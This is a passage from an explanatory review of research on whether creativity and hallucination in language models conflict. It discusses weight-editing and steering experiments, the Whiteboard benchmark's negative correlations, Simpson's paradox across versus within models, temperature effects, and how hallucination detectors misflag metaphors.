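Schapiro and colleagues tested factual knowledge separately, running each model five times on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The changed models' accuracy was 3.13 percentage points lower on average.

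They then tried to protect the models' knowledge by not changing any weight that also ranked high for 20 sample MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of weights they changed, but accuracy fell by another 0.71 points, while scores on the noun test rose slightly. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning depend on overlapping weights and can't be separated in those weights.

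This is better evidence on accuracy than the usefulness ratings, but twenty questions may be too few to identify the weights that matter for a broad exam. The researchers also acknowledge that their way of ranking weights could be responsible for the result. The exam doesn't test whether a model invents details when it writes freely.

The loss may not be specific to creativity. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested feature steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals to change its behavior. Steering lowered accuracy from 64.1 to 46.3 percent in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 85.5 to 73.4 percent in a 70-billion-parameter one. Asking for the same behavior in the prompt didn't lower accuracy. But changing a model's weights doesn't always lower accuracy either. The method that Schapiro and colleagues adapted had improved mathematics scores without reducing accuracy on MMLU.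 Making equally large changes to weights unrelated to creativity would help test whether the loss is specific to creativity.

The location of the weights that affect creativity is also uncertain. In CreativityNeuro, changing about the last half of the layers was enough, on average, for the full gain on the noun test, while Banerjee and colleagues linked divergent programs to early layers. The studies used different tasks and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but neither found a general creativity layer.

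Steering a model away from hallucination can also have side effects. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that steering models that describe images changed the length and wording of their descriptions and made the models more likely to stop early. A shorter description has less room for both errors and accurate detail, so a lower hallucination count doesn't always mean that a model has become better at telling true from false.

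### Which changes separate the two?

Changing the prompt offers the clearest sign that diversity can increase without a loss of accuracy. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) reports that asking a model for several responses at once made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did, with no loss of factual accuracy. More capable models benefited more. Diversity alone isn't creativity, but Mohsin and colleagues allow it as a measure of creativity in their equation, so this result contradicts the equation's prediction that any gain must reduce accuracy.

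Chain of Verification may also reduce hallucination without reducing creativity, since it usually raised divergent scores and left convergent scores about the same. Confirming this would require showing that it reduced hallucination in the same outputs. DoLa may reduce both hallucination and creativity, but the same evidence is missing. In He and colleagues' experiment, a higher temperature increased both variety and errors, while CreativityNeuro raised originality and slightly reduced knowledge. Whether creativity and accuracy conflict therefore seems to depend on how a model is changed.

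## Seventy-nine models scored for imagination and hallucination on the same answers

Whiteboard, a 2026 benchmark, measures imagination and hallucination in the same answers. Its developers gave 79 instruction-tuned models the same 80 prompts and found that models with higher imagination scores tended to hallucinate less. They conclude that imagination counteracts hallucination. The results suggest that an imaginative model needn't be unreliable, but they come from comparing different models, so they can't show what happens when someone raises the temperature of a single model.

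The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to 2026 releases such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The makers of those two have since released newer models. Each model answered every prompt once, with any reasoning mode turned off. Software scored 6,229 of the 6,320 planned answers, and the rest were missing or unreadable.

### What the prompts allow a model to invent

Each prompt sets out some facts or rules and gives the model permission to invent other things. Whiteboard calls this permission a license, and licensed invention is anything new that stays within it.

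One story prompt, "The Broken Compass", comes with a sheet of facts. A character named Priya remembers left and right by touch, the marble floor has raised cracks, and visitors have to get out without panicking. The compass must stay broken, the lights must keep flickering, and no emergency crew may arrive. The model is free to add sensory detail, dialogue and small actions. In one answer, Priya feels the cracks in the floor and uses them as a map to the exit. The fact sheet doesn't mention this idea, but it contains every fact the idea depends on. This answer got the top imagination score and no penalty for unsupported detail.

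Another prompt, "The Fog Market", is about Otto, who can identify coins by their weight and has to return a lost pouch. One model wrote that Otto recognized the coins as those used at Sima's spice stall, and that Sima knew whose pouch it was. Both claims counted as hallucinations, because coin weight can't identify a stall and the sheet doesn't say Sima knows the owner.

Other prompts ask for unusual uses of an object, a plan that uses only the listed tools, a hypothesis based on a table of evidence, or the consequences of one impossible premise. The developers distinguish seven kinds of imagination and ten kinds of hallucination. They calculate the scores from 116 signals and do not use a language model as a judge.

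This is a broad definition of hallucination. Otto's story departs from the fact sheet, but because it is fiction, it doesn't present its inventions as facts about the world. In a coding task, one model explained its reasoning before giving its program, although the prompt asked for only the answer, in a strict data format. Whiteboard recorded this under hallucination too. The scores therefore partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

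### The support gate

A model could easily seem imaginative by ignoring the rules, so Whiteboard has a support gate, which limits the credit for imagination when an answer's inventions go beyond what the prompt supports. The developers report three versions of the results: a raw version without the gate, a gated version, and a residual version that adds a further statistical correction.

The gate makes sense if imagination has to fit the task, but it can also create a negative correlation between imagination and hallucination scores. Suppose two models are equally inventive and both score 80 before the gate. The first supports 90 percent of its inventions and the second supports 50 percent. If the gate multiplies each score by the supported share, their imagination scores become 72 and 40, while their hallucination rates are 10 and 50 percent. The model with the higher imagination score now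 hallucinates less, although the two are equally inventive. Whiteboard's calculation is more complicated, but the same problem could arise.

A gate can also change which models rank highest. *CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) asked models to connect people or things through chains of facts. For example, the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar studied at UCLA, where Jared Diamond taught, and Diamond is a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Models scored higher for finding many different chains with specific links, but a chain with any false link earned nothing. Without that rule, Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.7, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 18.0. With it, GPT-5.5 ranked first and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 10.4.

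### Twenty-two negative correlations

Whiteboard's developers paired the seven kinds of imagination with nine of the ten kinds of hallucination. They calculated a rank correlation for each of the 63 pairs in all three versions, 189 in total.

With 189 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about nine would pass by chance even if no real relationship existed. The developers therefore used a stricter threshold that limits the expected share of false findings. Each correlation had to pass it three times: without controls, after controlling for scoring components that the two measures shared, and after controlling for the models' ability. Twenty-three passed, and 22 of those were negative. These are the main ones:

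| Imagination | Hallucination | Raw | Gated | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Transferring something that doesn't apply | did not pass | −0.72 | −0.81 |
| Hypothesis | Citing evidence that doesn't match | did not pass | −0.51 | −0.69 |
| Story from a fact sheet | Unsupported detail | −0.60 | −0.66 | −0.56 |
| Story from a fact sheet | Characters or things that change | −0.52 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
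| Impossible premise | Breaking the premise's logic | −0.56 | −0.59 | −0.61 |
| Code | Using functions that don't exist | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.60 |

The 22 negative results cover only nine pairs, because most of those pairs passed in more than one version. In 53 of the 63 pairs, no version passed. The median correlation was between −0.10 and −0.14, depending on the version, which is much weaker than the correlations in the table.

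The one positive result, +0.27, linked imaginative analogies to unsupported detail. The developers dismiss it as an artifact of the threshold because it only just passed. They may be right, but they counted a negative result that passed by an even smaller margin.

They also checked whether the overall pattern came from combining different prompts. For each of the 55 prompts that qualified, they correlated imagination with hallucination across the models. All 55 correlations were negative, with a median of −0.63, and 54 were statistically significant. So the result doesn't depend on a few unusual prompts or on some models getting easier questions.

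The developers sum up the relationship by writing that imagination "stands against" hallucination. They suggest that in each strong pair, the same skill affects both scores. For example, a model that can separate what an analogy carries over from what it doesn't will write better analogies and make fewer false transfers. This plausibly explains the nine pairs, but it is less convincing as a general claim about imagination, because so many pairs showed no clear relationship.

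### Does the scoring create the result?

The gate can't fully explain the negative correlations, because six of them appeared in the raw version. For stories, the correlation with unsupported detail was −0.60 without the gate and −0.66 with it. But the two strongest pairs in the residual version didn't pass in the raw version, so the gate or the later correction made a difference for those pairs.

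The raw results are also the least stable. When the developers removed each company's models in turn, the share of raw results that survived ranged from 17 percent (one of six) to 100 percent. At least 70 percent of the gated results and 86 percent of the residual ones survived. The developers accept that the raw version can't support their conclusion alone, but it best answers the objection about the gate.

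Controlling for shared components barely changed any of the correlations, which shows that the developers didn't simply count the same signal as a plus for imagination and a minus for hallucination. But different signals can measure nearly the same thing. In the story tasks, the imagination score includes signs that the narrative has support, and the hallucination score includes signs of unsupported detail, so the two scores can be related even without sharing a signal.

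The residual results have the same limitation. They show that the negative pattern remains when the scores are calculated another way, but not that the developers have separated inventiveness from obedience to the prompt. The two scores don't always trade off, however. Given the premise that footsteps glow for a minute, one model imagined security systems that detect the glow. Its answer received the top score for imagination and also the top score for breaking the rules, because the prompt had allowed no such technology.

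Human ratings provide a more independent check. Two annotators each rated 6,640 answers for imagination and unsupported content. Whiteboard's scores had correlations of 0.72 and 0.69 with the average human ratings, about as high as the agreement between the annotators. The developers had used one annotator's ratings to help set up the scoring, but the correlations with the other annotator's ratings were still 0.71 and 0.63.

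People therefore broadly agreed with each score, but their ratings didn't clearly confirm the relationship between the two. Across models, the correlation between human ratings of imagination and unsupported content was −0.14 (plausible range −0.37 to +0.11), compared with −0.41 for Whiteboard's overall scores. The developers acknowledge this gap and suggest that a single rating from 0 to 4 may be too coarse to show the pattern.

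General ability could also explain much of the overall correlation, which shrank from −0.41 to −0.09 after controlling for ability. Better models may write more imaginatively and follow the rules more closely. However, the developers' measure of ability was related to imagination, so controlling for it may have removed part of the relationship they wanted to test. The 22 negative results for specific pairs remained, though some became weaker.

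The models also differed very little in imagination. Differences between prompts explained 74.5 percent of the variation in scores, while those between models explained only 0.41 percent. Of 1,653 pairs of models, the test reliably distinguished 54. It is therefore much better for finding patterns across the whole group than for ranking individual models. But some of those patterns may depend on technical choices. In an earlier version of the benchmark, most of the main results disappeared when the developers replaced the language software and lists of common answers used to calculate the imagination scores.

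### Comparing models is different from changing one

For each prompt, Whiteboard's developers compared one model's answer with other models' answers, and their main test used a fixed temperature for each task. Their data therefore don't show the regularity "within" models that they describe. Imagination and hallucination can be negatively correlated across models even if raising the temperature makes every model more imaginative and less accurate.

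Here are two invented models at two temperatures:

| Model | Temperature | Imagination | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 70 | 10% |
| A | 1.0 | 78 | 16% |
| B | 0.2 | 40 | 30% |
| B | 1.0 | 48 | 36% |

At either temperature, A is more imaginative than B and hallucinates less, so choosing between the models involves no trade-off. There is a trade-off in setting A's temperature, because the higher setting raises its imagination score by 8 points and its hallucination rate by 6 percentage points.

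Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of speed and accuracy in mental tests. People who answer faster also tend to be more accurate, but each person makes more mistakes when hurrying, so telling a slow student to rush would be bad advice.

The same thing happens in research on language models. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether a measure of similarity between languages predicted how well a model could apply what it had learned in one language to another. The correlation was −0.18 across all 396 results from three models, but it was positive within each model, from 0.37 to 0.60. A correlation can also disappear within groups, as in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), where a model's confidence and its reliance on its written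 reasoning had a correlation of −0.97 between languages but almost zero within each language.

Whiteboard's developers ran 43 of their models at two temperatures. The correlation between imagination and hallucination was −0.33 at a temperature of 0.85 and −0.72 at 0. The negative relationship between models therefore doesn't depend on random sampling, which may even obscure it by adding noise to each answer. But the developers don't report whether each model's own scores rose or fell between the two temperatures, a comparison that would directly test the claim about randomness. *Repeated Measures Correlation* describes a suitable method for estimating the relationship within individuals from several measurements of each one.

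### Five models at two temperatures

*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark paper, did report scores for the same models at different temperatures. The models wrote ten short answers to each of 100 open-ended science tasks, such as designing a transport system that uses quantum levitation to reduce traffic. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then rated the answers for originality from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations, and people checked some of the classifications. A hallucination counted as "defective" if the answer contained factual errors, contradicted itself or seriously violated scientific principles, without being innovative or useful.

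| Model | Originality, T = 0.4 | Originality, T = 1 | Defective, T = 0.4 | Defective, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.90 | 2.93 | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.75 | 2.85 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.69 | 2.80 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.57 | 2.62 | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.47 | 2.54 | 7.9% | 8.7% |

Raising the temperature increased both originality and defective hallucinations in all five models. Between models, however, the more original ones mostly had fewer defective answers. The two least original models had by far the most, and the rank correlation, calculated here from the table, was −0.7 at both temperatures. With only five models, that correlation could easily be due to chance. It may also come partly from the definition of "defective", since an innovative answer was less likely to count as defective.

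The increases within each model were small: on average, originality rose by 0.07 points on the five-point scale, and the share of defective answers rose from 3.1 to 4.0 percent. Two of the tested models were also the judges, so they rated their own answers. Still, the increases fit what He and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B. On factual questions, by contrast, temperature usually had little effect on how often newer models hallucinated.

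Changing the prompt had a different effect from changing the temperature. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* used a standard prompt that asked for novel, valuable, feasible and logically rigorous ideas, and also tested a looser prompt that didn't require feasibility or rigor. Originality rose in all six models tested with the looser prompt, and defective hallucinations fell. In GPT-4o, originality rose from 2.85 to 3.08 and defective answers fell from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. The ideas became slightly less feasible in every model.

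Giving relevant background information to the six models lowered both originality and defective hallucinations in every one. The trade-off depended on what the researchers changed, as it did in the intervention experiments.

### When a metaphor counts as an error

All these comparisons depend on detecting hallucinations correctly, which is harder in creative text. In *Hallucination or Creativity*, Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026) studied a system that turns scientific papers into stories for different audiences. A good story for beginners needs metaphors, simpler words and background that the paper doesn't contain. They found that several hallucination detectors flagged these as mistakes.

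They first built a measure of story quality called StoryScore. It adds up six parts, each scored from 0 to 1 and multiplied by a weight:

| Part | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Context recall | 0.3 | Share of the paper's vocabulary that appears in the story |
| BERTScore | 0.2 | Similarity in meaning to the paper |
| Prompt cleanliness | 0.2 | Absence of leftover instructions |
| Title coverage | 0.1 | Match with the planned section titles |
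| No redundancy | 0.1 | Absence of repeated phrases |
| No hallucination | 0.1 | Share of people and organizations named in the story that the paper also names |

Context recall, the part with the largest weight, can penalize good simplification. A story that replaces "convolutional neural network" with "a program that learns to recognize pictures" uses less of the paper's vocabulary, so its recall score may fall even though the explanation is sound. None of the parts measures whether readers find the story creative or engaging.

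The total can also hide a rise in hallucination. Argese and colleagues scored 76 stories from two versions of Qwen2.5, one with extra training for the task. The extra training raised the average StoryScore from 0.560 to 0.787. Most of the gain came from removing leftover instructions, which raised prompt cleanliness from 0.011 to 1. The no-hallucination score fell from 0.957 to 0.925, but its weight is only 0.1, so the drop hardly affected the total.

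The researchers then compared six ways to detect hallucinations and inspected the results by hand. One tool, MIRAGE, rewrites a passage several times and treats ideas that change or disappear as hallucinations. It wrongly flagged metaphors and explanations for nonexperts. GPT-5.1 came closer to human judgment when asked to find errors, but it flagged harmless background information because that information wasn't in the paper. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B missed some invented affiliations and flagged names that were in the paper.

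A hallucination detector that combined name recognition with a search for similar sentences raised a false alarm and missed a real error in the same story. The story compared HERMES, the image analysis system in the paper, to Hermes, the swift messenger of the Greek gods, and the detector flagged this reasonable analogy as a hallucination. The story also expanded the abbreviation FM as "flash memory" instead of "foundation models", and the detector missed it. A stricter detector would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

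Argese and colleagues eventually chose the simple check of people and organizations because it was stable and didn't penalize metaphors. It can't catch the flash memory mistake, which involves no person or organization. They describe examples of detector errors and recurring problems but don't report how often each detector was wrong.

### How detector errors change the trade-off

A detector's measured hallucination rate combines real errors it catches with sound text it wrongly flags:

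m = s · h + f · (1 − h)

Here h is the true share of sentences with an error, s is the share of those errors the detector catches, and f is the share of error-free sentences it flags. If metaphors raise f, creative text will seem less accurate than it is.

In this invented example, a plain story and a metaphorical one have the same number of real errors:

| | Plain story | Metaphorical story |
|---|---|---|
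| Sentences with a real error | 5% | 5% |
| Real errors caught | 80% | 80% |
| Sound sentences wrongly flagged | 2% | 15% |
| Measured hallucination rate | 6% | 18% |

The metaphorical story appears to have three times the hallucination rate, although the two are equally accurate. The opposite can happen if creative writing makes errors harder to spot. Suppose the detector never flags an accurate sentence in either story. If the metaphorical story has errors in 10 percent of its sentences and the detector catches only 30 percent of those, its measured rate would be 3 percent. The plain story's would be 4 percent, so the less accurate story would look better.

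Wadhwa and colleagues measured errors of this kind in CREATE. One researcher checked 346 of the models' factual links by searching the web. The automatic judge flagged 94 percent of the false links, but it also rejected 23 percent of the true ones. Almost half of the links it called false were true. A chain passes only if every link does, so if the judge's errors were independent, an entirely true chain of three links would pass only 46 percent of the time (0.77³). Obscure people and things were among the most common sources of error. A creative answer might use links like these, so the judge could make creativity look less compatible with accuracy than it is.

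Wrongly flagging creative text as hallucination would normally push the correlation between creativity and hallucination upward, so such errors probably don't explain Whiteboard's negative correlation. But a mistake in the support gate could push it downward. If both the gate and the hallucination check wrongly rejected the comparison with Hermes, the answer would lose credit for imagination and have a hallucination counted against it. Whiteboard keeps the two checks separate, which makes this less likely, but both could still make the same mistake.

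Whiteboard's annotators considered about a fifth of the unsupported content acceptable for the task. The share varied little between kinds of hallucination, from 18.7 to 22.8 percent. Sui and colleagues' finding that hallucinated replies read slightly more like stories might suggest that some kinds are especially welcome in creative work, but the annotators' judgments gave no sign of this.
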